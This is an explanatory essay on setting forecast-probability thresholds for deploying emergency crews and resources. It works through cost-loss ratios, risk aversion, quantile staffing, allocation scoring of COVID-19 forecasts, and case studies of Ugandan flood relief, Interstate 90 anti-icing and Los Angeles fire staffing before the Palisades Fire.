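Matte, Boucher and colleagues (2017), in *Moving beyond the cost–loss ratio*, object that C/L implicitly treats decision makers as indifferent to risk, which they rarely are in real emergencies. They propose a utility function, which converts each possible outcome into a measure of how good or bad it is for the person deciding. Laugesen, Thyer and colleagues (2023), in *Flexible forecast value metric suitable for a wide range of decisions*, build on this to extend relative economic value to cautious users. Their function is

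utility = −e^(−AE)/A,

where E is the financial outcome, negative for a loss, and A measures aversion to risk. For a choice between paying C and risking L, it implies a threshold of

(e^(AC) − 1)/(e^(AL) − 1).

When A is close to zero, this approximately equals the ordinary C/L. For the county, the table uses the levels of aversion that Laugesen and colleagues tested, with $200,000 as one unit. To make A easier to interpret, the middle column shows how much the chief would pay to avoid a coin toss that would win or lose the county $200,000.

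| A | Payment to avoid the coin toss | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 10% |
| 0.3 | $30,000 | 8.7% |
| 1 | $87,000 | 6.1% |
| 5 | $172,000 | 0.4% |

Slight caution doesn't change any of the county's decisions. The chief would add the 8% days only if avoiding the coin toss were worth more than about $46,000. That would be a strange amount for a county with a budget of hundreds of millions to pay, but it might be reasonable for a small district that one bad season could bankrupt.

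This function keeps the threshold the same however much the service has already lost that season. Laugesen and colleagues think this constant caution suits a public water manager. A fire district might prefer to become more cautious as its reserve runs out.

### Keeping the allowances separate

Many services are cautious without stating how cautious they are. Laugesen and colleagues report that river managers in Australia's southern Murray–Darling Basin act at fixed probability thresholds that implicitly assume some aversion to risk. If costs or forecasts change, it is hard to tell how much such a threshold should change.

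Caution can also enter the calculation more than once. If planners raise L from $200,000 to $330,000 because they dread a bad season, C/L has already fallen to 6%. If the chief chose the threshold by answering hypothetical questions about crews and fires, the answers probably reflect that dread too. And if forecasters have raised their probabilities to be cautious, lowering the threshold as well repeats the adjustment.

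Two allowances that each seem moderate can be excessive together. Suppose the county lowers its threshold to 6.1% to guard against large losses, then allows for forecast errors of up to 15 percentage points. Because 6.1 is less than half of 15, the minimax-regret rule sets the threshold to zero. The crews then come in every day, which costs more than never deploying them.

A short written record makes this kind of mistake easier to spot. The county's record might look like this if its council decided that it couldn't absorb the losses from a very bad season.

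| Entry | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of crews (C) | $20,000 a day | Overtime and fuel |
| Avoidable loss (L) | $200,000 | Average damage, with nothing added for dread |
| C/L | 10% | |
| Forecast probability | As calibrated | No shading |
| Allowance for forecast error | None | Range for the 8% days has a midpoint of 9% |
| Allowance for large losses | 4 points lower | Council's limit on losses in one season |
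| Action threshold | 6% | Adds about $80,000 to the average season |

The council, rather than the forecaster, should set the allowance for large losses, because the right amount depends on the county's finances. The allowance for forecast error should be temporary. Once the county has recorded enough outcomes over successive seasons to show which way the forecasts err, it should correct the probabilities and remove that allowance.

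## Deciding how many crews to send and where

So far the county has brought in either all of its extra crews or none. Most services also have to decide how many crews to bring in, and where to send them when there aren't enough for every district. For this they need a forecast that gives a probability for each possible number of calls, not just for a single event.

### How many crews to hire

Suppose each crew can answer one call. A crew costs C whether or not it has work, and each unanswered call causes a loss of L. If x crews are already on duty, another will help only if there are more than x calls, so it is worth hiring when the probability of more than x calls is above C/L. This is the yes-or-no threshold applied to one crew at a time.

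The same rule follows from the total cost. Let Y be the number of calls and F(x) the forecast probability of x calls or fewer. The expected cost is

Cx + L × E[max(0, Y − x)],

where E is the average over the forecast. Increasing x slightly raises the first term at a rate of C. It lowers the second at a rate of L[1 − F(x)], because extra staff help only when need exceeds x. The cost is lowest where the two rates are equal, which gives

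F(x) = 1 − C/L.

The service should therefore staff to the 1 − C/L quantile of forecast need. Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2024) derive this in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* and note that the problem has received much attention in supply chain management and meteorology. Crews come in whole numbers, so the service hires the smallest number x for which F(x) is at least 1 − C/L.

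In another hypothetical case, each crew costs $20,000 and each unanswered call costs $200,000, so the service should staff to the 90th percentile of calls. Calls follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent calls, with a mean of 4. The table shows expected costs in thousands of dollars.

| Crews | Chance of more calls than crews | Cost of crews | Loss from unanswered calls | Total |
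|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37% | 80 | 156 | 236 |
| 5 | 21% | 100 | 82 | 182 |
| 6 | 11% | 120 | 39 | 159 |
| 7 | 5% | 140 | 17 | 157 |
| 8 | 2% | 160 | 7 | 167 |
| 9 | 1% | 180 | 2 | 182 |

Hiring seven crews costs the least, although on average about three will have nothing to do. A chief who hired four because the forecast average was four would pay 79 more.

If the forecast mean is 3 instead of 4, the rule gives 5 crews and the cost rises by 25. If the forecast mean is 5, the rule gives 8 crews and the cost rises by 10. An error of two calls adds 79 if the forecast is too low and about 25 if it is too high. As with the yes-or-no decision, a shortage can cost much more than a surplus. Small errors may add no cost, since the rule gives 7 crews for any forecast mean from 3.9 to 4.6.

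A forecast can also have the right mean and lead to the wrong number of crews. Suppose calls average 4 but have a variance of 12, instead of the 4 that a Poisson distribution implies. If they follow a negative binomial distribution, a common choice for such data, the best number is 9 crews, at a cost of 232. A service that trusted the Poisson forecast and hired 7 would pay 241. It could discover the error by counting the days on which calls exceeded crews, which would be 14% of days instead of the 5% implied by the Poisson forecast.

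### Hiring in two stages

Real demand often varies more than a Poisson model allows. In *Prediction-Driven Surge Planning with Application to Emergency Department Nurse Staffing*, Hu, Chan and Dong cite evidence of this from hospital emergency departments. Managers there set most of the staffing weeks ahead. A few hours before a shift, when they have a much better forecast, they can add "surge" nurses at higher pay.

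Suppose half of all days are quiet, with an average of 2 calls, and half are busy, with an average of 6, but the service learns which kind of day it is only that morning. If it has to hire every crew in advance, the best number is 8, at an expected cost of $191,000. If it can also call in crews that morning for $30,000 each, 50% more than crews hired in advance, it should hire 5 in advance and add 4 on busy days. That lowers the expected cost to $178,000.

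Hu and colleagues prove that surge staffing saves the most money when a shift's average demand is itself hard to predict, rather than when demand varies only by chance around a known average. Under their two-stage rule, managers hire enough base staff for average demand plus an allowance for uncertainty, then add more if a later forecast shows they are needed. In simulations of a New York emergency department, the rule cut annual staffing costs by 10% to 16%, or $2 million to $3 million, while average waits stayed below 30 minutes. The 16% saving is relative to a single-decision version of the quantile rule.

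### Dividing a fixed number of crews

On a bad day the service may have only K crews, even if the quantile rule recommends more. If unanswered calls do equal harm everywhere, the best way to divide the crews is to give every place the same forecast probability of having enough.

Suppose one district has a 10% chance of needing more crews than it has, and another has a 30% chance. Moving a small amount of staff from the first to the second raises expected unmet need in the first by 0.1 per crew moved and lowers it in the second by 0.3. The service should keep moving staff until the two chances are equal. Each district then receives the same quantile of its own forecast, with the quantile set so that the allocations add up to K, the total number of crews available. Gerding and colleagues note that people often attribute this solution to Hadley and Whitin's 1963 work on inventories.

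Because crews can't be split, the districts' chances of falling short can be only roughly equal. The chief can assign crews one at a time, each to the district with the highest remaining chance of falling short. Suppose a steady district and an erratic one both have a mean forecast of 4 calls, with variances of 4 and 12. If there are 14 crews, the steady district should get 6 and the erratic one 8, which leaves the steady district with an 11% chance of falling short and the erratic one with a 10% chance. If there are only 5 crews, the steady district should get 3 of them, because it is more likely to have at least 3 calls.

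During a busy fire season, the US Wildland Fire Service told the Associated Press that it was prioritizing pre-positioning crews where wildfire was most likely, FireRescue1 reports. This is a sensible start, but the most dangerous area shouldn't get every crew, because the tenth crew there may do less good than the first crew in a less dangerous area.

### Two locations and a doubled forecast

Gerding and colleagues use an example with two locations whose forecast needs average 1 and 4 units. Both forecasts are exponential distributions, in which larger needs are steadily less likely. The quantile at level τ is −σ ln(1 − τ), where σ is the mean, so the best division is always in proportion to the means. With 5 units, the locations get 1 and 4, and each has a 63% forecast chance of having enough. With 10 units, they get 2 and 8, and the chance rises to 86%.

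Suppose the locations turn out to need 1 and 10 units. With 5 units available, the second location is 6 short, but no division could have done better because the total need was 11. With 10 units available, the second location is 2 short while 1 unit sits idle at the first. Someone who knew the needs in advance would have left only 1 unmet.

The allocation score is this avoidable part of the unmet need:

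Σ max(0, yᵢ − xᵢ) − max(0, Σ yᵢ − K),

where yᵢ is the need in place i and xᵢ is the amount that the forecast led the service to send there. The forecast scores 0 with 5 units and 1 with 10. Lower is better, and the score is proper. It tends to be highest when supply is close to total need. If there is far too little, almost every unit gets used wherever it goes, and if there is plenty, every place has enough.

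If the forecaster doubles both means, to 2 and 8, the division of crews and the score stay the same, although the forecast is badly wrong about how much each place will need.

Uniform overforecasting leaves the division unchanged here because the two forecasts have the same shape, but it can do harm when the shapes differ. If a forecaster doubled every possible number of calls in the steady and erratic districts, the 14 crews would appear much scarcer than they are. The forecast's best division would switch from 6 and 8 to 8 and 6, which would add about $35,000 a day to the expected loss.

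Doubling the forecasts can be harmless when a service is dividing crews it already has, but it is expensive when the service still has to decide how many units to buy. At a cost-loss ratio of 10%, the original exponential forecasts imply buying 11.5 units for the two locations, and the doubled ones imply 23. If the original forecasts are right, the doubled ones raise the expected cost by 42%.

### Calibration between places

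Errors that differ from place to place are more dangerous when crews are scarce. If the forecaster doubles only the first location's mean, the 10 units split into 3.3 and 6.7 instead of 2 and 8. If the original forecasts were right, this new split raises expected unmet need by 17%. When the units are ventilators, that means more patients go without one because the forecaster overestimated need at the first location.

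The county would have this problem if two of its districts shared one set of extra crews. Suppose the risk of a severe fire is 15% in a canyon and 8% in a valley. The high forecaster would estimate 22% and 12%, and the low forecaster 8% and 4%, so the chief would send the crews to the canyon if either one covered both districts. But if the low forecaster covered the canyon and the high one covered the valley, the chief would see 8% and 12% and mistakenly send the crews to the valley, adding $14,000 to the day's expected loss.

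A reliability diagram that pools both districts could hide such errors, so the service should compare forecast and actual need separately for each district. The division of crews may still be sound if actual need is about half the forecast in both districts, but if it is half the forecast in one and double in the other, crews are going to the wrong place. Each district has a shorter record than the whole county, so the service will need several seasons to tell such a pattern from chance.

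Forecast errors may also differ between social groups. *Auditing the fairness of the US COVID-19 forecast hub’s case prediction models* examines whether errors in county forecasts are associated with residents' race or ethnicity, controlling for age and underlying health conditions, and runs a similar analysis for how urban a county is. When forecasts are used to divide supplies, the direction of the errors matters as well as their size, because counties whose forecasts are consistently too low compared with everyone else's will get less than their share.

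### The COVID-19 study

Gerding and colleagues applied the allocation score to forecasts of hospital admissions during the first Omicron wave in the United States, from November 2021 to February 2022. The forecasts came from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected them weekly from research teams and also combined them into ensembles. Gerding and colleagues imagined an official dividing 15,000 units of a medical resource among the 50 states and Washington, DC, two weeks ahead, with each new patient needing one unit. That supply was more than enough before and after the wave, but too little at its peak.

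They compared the results with the weighted interval score, a common measure of accuracy for epidemic forecasts. For each place, it averages the penalties for errors at many quantiles of the forecast. Each quantile is the right amount to buy for some ratio of cost to loss. Like the Brier score for yes-or-no decisions, the score therefore combines the losses of many hypothetical buyers, none of whom has to divide a fixed supply.

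The table shows averages over 13 weeks for the nine models that submitted forecasts every week. Lower is better for both scores.

| Forecast or rule | Allocation score | Weighted interval score |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDhub-ensemble | 389 | 70 |
| Division by population | 464 | – |
| COVIDhub-trained_ensemble | 483 | 87 |
| CU-select | 502 | 81 |
| JHUAPL-SLPHospEns | 526 | 67 |
| COVIDhub-baseline | 594 | 93 |
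| JHUAPL-Bucky | 643 | 112 |
| MUNI-ARIMA | 707 | 116 |
| JHUAPL-Gecko | 929 | 110 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 1,473 | 155 |

No individual model did better than dividing the supply by population, which requires no forecast. The Hub's main ensemble did better, at 389 against 464 (lower is better), but two other ensembles did not. One of those two, JHUAPL-SLPHospEns, had the best weighted interval score of all. Apart from that ensemble, the rankings by allocation and by weighted interval score were broadly similar, with the same four models at the top.

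The models' rankings by weighted interval score and by allocation score differed much more in single weeks. For 3 January 2022, near the national peak, JHUAPL-Bucky had the second-best weighted interval score of ten models but the third-worst allocation score. Its forecasts were closer to the truth than CU-select's in many states, but using them to allocate resources would have sent too much to Pennsylvania and Michigan, and too little to Florida and California. CU-select's forecasts were generally too low, but it had the best allocation score because its forecasts reflected the states' relative needs more accurately.

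The ensemble's advantage over division by population is small, at 75 units per forecast date, or 0.5% of the supply, and all 13 dates come from one wave. On 3 January, division by population did slightly better, at 865 against the ensemble's 873. Omicron reached the whole country within weeks, which probably helped a rule that treats every state alike. Forecasts might help more in an outbreak that hit some regions months before others.

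The comparison is also slightly unfair to the forecasters, who didn't know they would be scored this way. They submitted 23 quantiles for each state, and the researchers had to fill in the rest of each distribution. Gerding and colleagues acknowledge that the score isn't proper when applied afterwards like this. They suggest that a forecasting hub could announce the score in advance and ask teams to submit their recommended divisions directly.

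If the supply, K, is uncertain, an analyst can average the allocation score over a range of values. For 3 January, CU-select still ranked first when the researchers gave equal weight to every supply from 200 to 60,000. USC-SI_kJalpha fell from fourth to eighth, counting division by population as one of the ranked methods.

### Unequal harm, travel and later moves

The allocation score treats an unmet need as equally harmful everywhere. Gerding and colleagues list this among three main limits of their method and suggest giving more weight to places with more vulnerable populations. The service would then equalise the chance of falling short multiplied by the harm of an unmet need, rather than the chance alone. If an unmet need were twice as harmful in the first of the two locations, that location would get about 2.6 of the 10 units instead of 2. Its chance of falling short would be 8%, half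 that of the other location.

The method also divides resources only once, with no chance to move them later, assumes that the division doesn't affect need, and ignores the cost of transport. These assumptions all suit ventilators better than fire crews, who take hours to arrive, can be moved the next day, and may stop a fire from needing more crews.

Research on ambulances also accounts for travel time and the effect of each dispatch on later calls. *Policies for the Operation of an Ambulance Fleet under Uncertainty* (Guigues, Kleywegt and Nascimento, 2026) presents a method that estimates how often calls near each station would find no ambulance available, and the expected cost of those shortages. When a call comes in, the method weighs the response time against the increase in expected cost at the station that loses an ambulance. It may make a less urgent patient wait so that an ambulance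 stays free. In the simplest version, an ambulance that finishes a job goes to the station where it would reduce the expected cost most. By the same reasoning, the next crew should go to the district most likely to have too few crews.

Guigues and colleagues simulated the method with emergency call data from Rio de Janeiro. They penalized each minute of delay four times as heavily for urgent calls as for other calls, and added a penalty for sending the wrong type of ambulance. In most cases the method had a lower average total penalty than nine earlier methods, and its response times were among the best. It did less well when ambulances were few, because it estimates each station's readiness as if the stations never helped one another. Services that are very short of ambulances therefore have less reason to adopt it. The researchers present their penalties only as examples, since nobody has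 accurately measured how response time affects survival for most emergencies other than cardiac arrest.

For cardiac arrest, a dispatcher may also have to decide whether to send one ambulance or two. In *Selective Ambulance Dispatch Under Contextual Travel-Time Uncertainty*, Lin, Long and Nguyen (2026) propose sending a second only when it could plausibly arrive earlier than the first by more than a set amount. Working with the Hong Kong Fire Services Department, they tested this rule on past cases and in simulations. The rule gave a better trade-off between response time and ambulances used than dispatching by fixed territories or by Google's travel times.

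Moving staff is harder when they need notice. *Dynamic Redeployment of Nurses Across Hospitals* (2025) plans temporary transfers and revises them as new demand figures arrive. Brief transfers over long distances waste money on travel, while lengthy transfers leave nurses in the wrong place when demand shifts. The study also tested a cautious method that allows for forecast error by sending extra staff early. This helped mainly when demand was rising quickly or the forecasts were too low.

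#### Crews for several wildfires at once

The crews sent to a wildfire today affect how much help it will need tomorrow. Alvelos (2026) models the decision in two stages, placing crews before anyone knows where fires will start and moving them afterwards. *Predictive and Prescriptive AI toward Optimizing Wildfire Suppression* (Boussioux, Jacquillat and colleagues, 2026) models daily crew assignments to fires already burning, allowing for travel and compulsory rest.

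The researchers first had to estimate how much crews slow a fire. Managers sent more crews to the worst fires, so past records can make crews look less effective than they are. To correct for this, the researchers used weather, terrain and other conditions to predict how many crews each fire would normally get and how much it would normally grow. They found that fires with more crews than predicted grew less than predicted.

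Next, they compared their plan with simpler ways of assigning crews in the summers of 2023 and 2024.

| Crews assigned by | Estimated acres saved, compared with no crews |
|---|---|
| Chance | 95,278 |
| Size of fire | 106,905 |
| Distance | 152,058 |
| Predicted effect over the next day | 170,135 |
| Optimised plan | 332,109 |

Sending crews to the largest fires was hardly better than assigning them at random, because a fire's present size is a poor guide to how much it will grow. The optimised plan looked several days ahead. For seven fires in northern California in July 2024, it left some fires with few or no crews and moved crews between fires as conditions changed. Letting regions share crews saved another 47,982 acres.

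These estimated reductions in burned area are probably too optimistic. Boussioux and colleagues judged the plan with the same model of fire growth that they used to create it, and that model treats growth as certain once the number of crews is known. Choosing the plan with the largest predicted reduction will tend to send crews to fires where the model exaggerates what they can do, leaving other fires without them. The model also leaves out days when a fire grew by more than 4,000 acres, and the comparison counts acres rather than homes. Even by the model's estimate, the optimised plan reduced the area burned by only 4.3% in 2023 and 2.1% in 2024.

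Axios' *AI's growing role in wildfire response* (2026) reports that American agencies already use AI to detect fires and send crews sooner, but describes the work of Boussioux and colleagues as research into how AI could help officials choose between fires. Boussioux and colleagues leave uncertainty about where fires will start and how they will spread to future work. Until someone adds it, a fire chief could compare the plan's predicted growth for each fire with its actual growth, checking especially whether sending crews saved less than predicted.

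## What happened when services deployed on forecasts

A service caught unprepared by a flood or a fire may have had a bad forecast, chosen a bad threshold, or failed to act on either. These failures are easy to confuse afterwards because the crews were absent in every case, but they need different remedies. A better weather model won't help a department that leaves its engines unstaffed despite an accurate warning, and lowering the threshold does little if the forecast risk is no higher on dangerous days than on quiet ones.

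### Flood relief in Uganda

Humanitarian agencies have often failed to act on good forecasts because the money arrives only after the disaster. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues (2015) describe the 2011 Somali famine, which followed 11 months of early warnings. During several months of urgent warnings, donors gave only 47% of what the main appeal had requested. Within two months after famine was declared, they had given more than the full amount originally requested.

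Forecast-based financing is meant to prevent this by settling in advance which forecast will trigger action, what the action will be and how it will be paid for. *Action-based flood forecasting for triggering humanitarian action* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2016) describes a pilot in Teso, a swampy region of north-eastern Uganda where floods cut roads, ruin crops and spread disease. The German Red Cross set up a fund to pay for action by the Uganda Red Cross as soon as a forecast reached an agreed probability.

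In workshops, the Ugandan disaster managers discussed the costs of acting successfully, acting in vain and failing to act. For each action, they estimated how many times out of ten they would accept acting in vain. For three actions they settled on about five.

| Action | Time to complete | How long it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Giving out jerry cans, soap and chlorine tablets | 4 days | 30 days |
| Digging trenches around homes | 4 days | 90 days |
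| Bagging food and moving it to high ground | 7 days | 30 days |

The team dropped evacuation because about a quarter of respondents would not accept even one needless evacuation. Their worry was reasonable, since a needless evacuation can badly damage an agency's reputation. But dropping evacuation has the same effect as setting its threshold at 100%. With a threshold of, say, 80%, needless evacuations would have been rare, and people would still have been evacuated before a nearly certain flood.

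The figure of five in ten is also uncertain. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues point out that people who answer "50%" often mean they aren't sure. An action threshold depends on costs, so even a firm limit on wasted actions would not be one.

#### Choosing the flood level and the trigger

The project had very little local data, and only one of the two rivers in its area had a gauge. It relied on GloFAS, a global system that estimates river flow from 51 versions of the weather forecast, and nobody had adjusted the model to either river.

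To decide how much water counted as a flood, the researchers compared GloFAS's estimates of past flow on the ungauged river with reports of flooding from 2009 to 2014. Eight reports came from disaster records. The researchers found another 13 by searching 3,726 newspaper articles with software and checking the results by hand. They chose the 95th percentile of flow, a level the river exceeds on one day in 20. Estimated flow passed that level in 2010, 2011 and 2012, the years with recorded disasters, but not in 2013 or 2014. A level below the 93rd percentile would have added years without disasters, and one above the 99th would have left very few flood years. The match was still rough, because in 2012 the reports came well after the estimated peak.

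Next, they looked for a forecast probability at which no more than half of the actions would be in vain, by comparing forecasts with gauge readings from the other river over 2,014 days. A reliability diagram couldn't show whether the forecasts were calibrated, because the 95% confidence intervals ran from nearly 0 to nearly 100%. GloFAS had put the chance of a flood four days ahead at zero on 1,688 days, which left 326 days for all the other probabilities.

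#### How long an action lasts

A month's supply of chlorine tablets protects a family just as well if a flood forecast for Monday comes on Saturday instead. The researchers therefore counted an action as justified if a flood came at any time during the action's lifetime, the period for which it still helps, which they set at 30 days for the test. They also assumed that the Red Cross would not repeat an action until its lifetime was over, so a forecast that stayed high for three weeks led to one action instead of 21.

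A long action lifetime lowers the false alarm ratio even if the forecast is no better. Suppose the 100 or so flood days in the record had come in four separate spells of 25 days. An action begun on a random day would coincide with a flood 5% of the time if it lasted one day, 11% if it lasted 30 days and 23% if it lasted 90 days. To judge what the forecast contributes, a service should compare its results with those of acting on random days, using the same lifetime.

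How long an action's protection lasts also changes which probability matters. Before handing out a month's supply of tablets, the Red Cross needs to know the chance of at least one flood during that month, which may be much higher than the chance on any single day. Acting when the one-day chance reaches 30% can therefore be in vain less than half the time.

#### The chance of an intolerable system

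The record contained so few floods that the false alarm ratio could easily have been wrong. To estimate the possible error, the researchers resampled the record 10,000 times in blocks of 60 days, which kept wet spells together. If the Red Cross had acted at a forecast probability of 30%, more than half of its actions would have been in vain in 24% of the resampled records. This share fell to 19% with a trigger of 50% and 18% with a trigger of 70%.

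The managers therefore had roughly a one-in-five chance of getting a system they had said they would not tolerate. That figure is uncertain because the record contains only about 34 blocks, most of which probably had no flood. However, reports of past floods were incomplete, so the researchers expected the record to overstate how often action was in vain.

Raising the trigger from 30% to 70% would have reduced the risk of an intolerable system by only six percentage points and left more floods without any preparation. A limit on acting in vain doesn't account for the harm from missed floods. Comparing the cost of tablets and trenches with the disease and damage they prevent would probably have favoured the lower trigger.

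In November 2015 a forecast reached the trigger for the first time, and the Red Cross handed out purification tablets, soap, shovels and storage bags. The region then reported flooding. This was the first time the local branch had used a preparedness fund before reports of a disaster came in, so the scheme had overcome the usual failure to act. But one success is weak evidence that the forecasts were reliable, because a system that acted in vain 60% of the time would still have had a 40% chance of getting its first action right. The researchers were still studying how much the supplies had helped when they published their paper.

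Later results might not be comparable because the developers had already updated GloFAS several times. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues warn that each update requires rechecking the flood level and the trigger, unless forecasters correct the new version so that its normal range of flows stays the same.

### Ice on a mountain highway

Interstate 90 carries 20 million vehicles a year across the Cascade Mountains in Washington State. Between 1992 and 2004, closures at Snoqualmie Pass averaged 120 hours a year and cost at least $17.5 million annually. Crews can spread chemicals before ice forms (anti-icing) or melt the ice afterwards.

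*Probabilistic Weather Forecasting for Winter Road Maintenance* (Berrocal, Raftery and colleagues, 2010) calculates what different forecasts would have cost the state over two past winters. Anti-icing cost about $100,000 a day, while estimates of the loss from a closure ranged from $1 million to $18 million a day. With a loss of $1 million a day, the threshold for anti-icing is 10%, the same as the county's.

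#### From a temperature to a probability

The usual forecast gave a single temperature and a single amount of precipitation for each place, 12 hours ahead. The researchers used errors from the previous 20 days to turn these into probabilities. For example, if the forecast is 1°C and the errors follow a normal distribution with a typical error of about 1.7°C, the chance of freezing is about 28%. The researchers found no sign that temperature and precipitation were related after accounting for the forecasts, so they could multiply the two chances. With a 60% chance of precipitation, the chance of ice is 0.28 × 0.6, or about 17%. A manager who read "1°C" as "no ice" would leave the road untreated, although the risk was well above the threshold.

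A manager responsible for the whole road needs to know the chance of ice somewhere along it, which depends on whether forecast errors at different places are related. If ten places each have a 5% chance of ice, the chance of ice in at least one is about 40% if their errors are independent, but only 5% if the same error affects them all. The researchers tried a simple model that treated the errors as independent and a spatial model that allowed errors at nearby places to be related.

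#### What each forecast would have cost

Ice formed somewhere along the road on 103 of the 275 nights in the test. The table shows what would have happened if managers had followed each forecast, treating the road whenever a probability exceeded 10%. The ensemble consists of eight runs of the weather model from different starting conditions. Costs are in millions of dollars.

| Forecast or policy | Nights treated | Treated without ice | Ice without treatment | Total cost |
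|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never treat | 0 | 0 | 103 | 103.0 |
| Single forecast | 110 | 42 | 35 | 46.0 |
| Single forecast, bias corrected | 99 | 32 | 36 | 45.9 |
| Ensemble | 161 | 73 | 15 | 31.1 |
| Always treat | 275 | 172 | 0 | 27.5 |
| Spatial model | 225 | 123 | 1 | 23.5 |
| Simple model | 212 | 111 | 2 | 23.2 |
| Perfect foresight | 103 | 0 | 0 | 10.3 |

The simple model would have halved the cost of following the single forecast, saving about $11 million a winter, but treating the road every night would have achieved most of that saving without any forecast. Compared with treating every night, the simple model would have saved $4.3 million over two winters, a relative economic value of 0.25. The single forecast's relative economic value was −1.08.

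The single forecast's main fault was its hidden threshold. At one of the highest stations, its temperatures were off by an average of only 1.6°C the previous winter, and correcting its bias reduced the total cost by just $100,000. A manager could have done better with the same forecast by treating the road whenever it predicted less than, say, 2°C, although the researchers didn't test such a rule.

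The ensemble gave probabilities, but following it was still worse than treating the road every night. With eight runs, its lowest probability above zero was 12.5%, so managers would have left the road untreated only when no run predicted ice. Ice formed on 13% of those nights. Following a forecast beats constant treatment only if ice forms on less than 10% of the nights left untreated. The share was 3% with the simple model and 2% with the spatial model.

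Choosing a forecast by overall calibration would have favoured the ensemble, although the simple model cost least. In the Brier score decomposition for ice anywhere along the road, the ensemble had a reliability penalty of 0.037, compared with 0.080 for the spatial model and 0.103 for the simple one. The two models made up for this with much higher resolution. Chance may have inflated both the penalties and the resolution, because each bin held only a few nights.

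The spatial model was better calibrated than the simple one for the whole road, but it cost $300,000 more. It led to 13 more treatments and prevented one more miss. If the spatial model had caught one more icy night that the simple one missed, the cost ranking would have reversed, so the costs don't show that either is better.

#### How far the saving depends on the costs

The case for using the forecast weakens quickly if closures cost more than $1 million. Compared with treating every night, the simple model avoided 63 treatments, saving $6.3 million, but had two misses. If a miss cost more than $3.15 million, treating every night would have been cheaper than following the model at a 10% threshold. A lower threshold would then be right, but crews could stay at home on fewer nights.

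By the state's own figures, closures cost an average of about $3.5 million a day. But an icy night doesn't always close the road for a day, so the loss per miss may well be lower. The single forecast's 35 misses, at $1 million each, come to $17.5 million a winter, which matches the state's minimum estimate of what closures cost. That estimate covers different years, so the match may be a coincidence. The cost of treatment also leaves out the damage that the chemicals do to streams, soil and vehicles.

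Past winters can also be a poor guide. In the winter before the test, ice formed on only 9 of 131 nights, or 7%. A manager relying on that base rate would never have treated the road, and would have lost $103 million over the next two winters.

Nobody used these forecasts to operate the highway. The researchers also lacked reliable observations of the road surface, so they counted a night as icy if a weather station recorded freezing air temperatures and precipitation between 1 and 4 a.m. On some of those nights, the road may have been warm enough to stay free of ice.

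### Los Angeles before the Palisades Fire

The weather forecasts before the Palisades Fire were good. On 2 January 2025, five days before the fire, NIFC warned of above-normal fire potential in Southern California. On 4 January the National Weather Service predicted gusts of up to 90 mph in the mountains and 60 to 70 mph nearer the coast. It later recorded gusts of 60 to 90 mph in the area, according to LAFD.

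The department's own figures were less accurate. Its forecast put humidity at 12%, but actual humidity stayed at or below 5%. This didn't change the danger rating, because the department's burning index was still 268, and anything above 162 counts as extreme. But errors in humidity and fuel moisture on a state worksheet led the department to use only a third of the crews and equipment for which it could have claimed reimbursement.

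None of these forecasts gave the chance of a fire too large for the crews already on duty, which is what a chief would need to compare with C/L. The department didn't have a probability threshold either. Until 2017, an extreme rating was enough to staff the extra engines. That year the wording changed from "shall staff" to "consider staffing", and a senior officer then made the decision using a list of ten factors, such as recent rain and the availability of aircraft. Cost was not on the list, but LAFD found that the decision was "overwhelmingly based on perceived financial constraints".

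#### The engines that stayed empty

*Records show LAFD did not increase staffing, engines before wildfire* (Pringle, Tchekmedyian and Smith, 2025) reported that Los Angeles Fire Department commanders planned to staff only five of more than 40 extra engines. By 8 a.m. on 7 January, volunteers had staffed three of the five. The department had also moved nine on-duty engines to the San Fernando Valley and Hollywood. It placed no extra engines in the Palisades.

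Kristin Crowley, then the fire chief, defended these choices by saying the department had to protect the whole city, and that calls doubled to 3,000 that day as the wind brought down trees and power lines. A battalion chief said there weren't enough vehicles for the 1,000 firefighters on the outgoing shift. That was a good reason not to keep all 1,000, but staffing the available vehicles required only 225 more people. Rick Crawford, a former battalion chief, said he would have placed at least 25 of the extra engines near the hillsides, including in the Palisades, and kept 17 for other calls.

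Jason Hing, who was in charge of emergency operations, said that staffing had been similar on earlier red flag days. This is weak evidence that the staffing was adequate, because if each such day had a 10% risk of a disastrous fire, ten in a row would still pass without one about a third of the time.

Hing also argued that "there was no way anybody was going to catch that fire." This is a stronger defence than the cost of overtime, because the threshold depends on how much damage extra crews can prevent. Suppose 225 extra firefighters would have cost $3,000 each, or $675,000 in total. The threshold is about 7% if they would save ten $1 million homes in a typical disastrous fire, and about 68% if they would save only one. If they would save none, the department should never pay for them. Strong winds make a disastrous fire more likely but can also make crews less effective, so extra crews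 may not do the most good on the most dangerous day.

Events that day give some support to both sides. In Hollywood, 28 fire companies and all the water-dropping helicopters quickly stopped a wind-driven fire that began shortly before the one in the Palisades, but the Hollywood fire had burned into a small bowl, which may have made it easier to contain. The county fire department also had extra crews, and FireRescue1 reports that it sent some of them to the Palisades before the Eaton Fire broke out in Altadena. The Eaton Fire still destroyed more than 9,000 homes and other structures. Extra crews don't guarantee success, but preventing even a small share of such losses would pay for many shifts.

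#### A failure to act on the department's own rating

The department also failed to follow its own rating after the fire started. On a day with a burning index of 268, dispatchers should have sent 27 fire companies to a brush fire. They sent seven, the number for a day with an index below 162. A battalion chief on his way to the fire asked for 20 more engine companies, but dispatchers sent only some of them. A better forecast or a lower threshold for calling in crews would not have prevented this mistake.

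The fire also began where another had burned on New Year's Day. FireRescue1's *LAFD admits failures in Palisades Fire response after independent report* (2026) says investigators found the department had ignored warnings that the earlier fire was smouldering and could reignite. Those warnings concerned one particular hillside, while the weather forecasts covered a whole region. Even a perfectly calibrated citywide forecast could have been too low for the Palisades, where a likely source of ignition was already present. The cheapest response would have been to send a crew back to that hillside, whatever the department decided about the other engines.

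#### What later reviews found

The department accepted in its own review that saving money was no substitute for preparation. It also pointed out that replacing "shall" with "consider" left the decision to one person, whose judgment could be biased or complacent. The department had adopted about three-quarters of the review's 42 recommendations within months, according to Firehouse's *Edits to Palisades Fire After-Action Report Raise Questions*.

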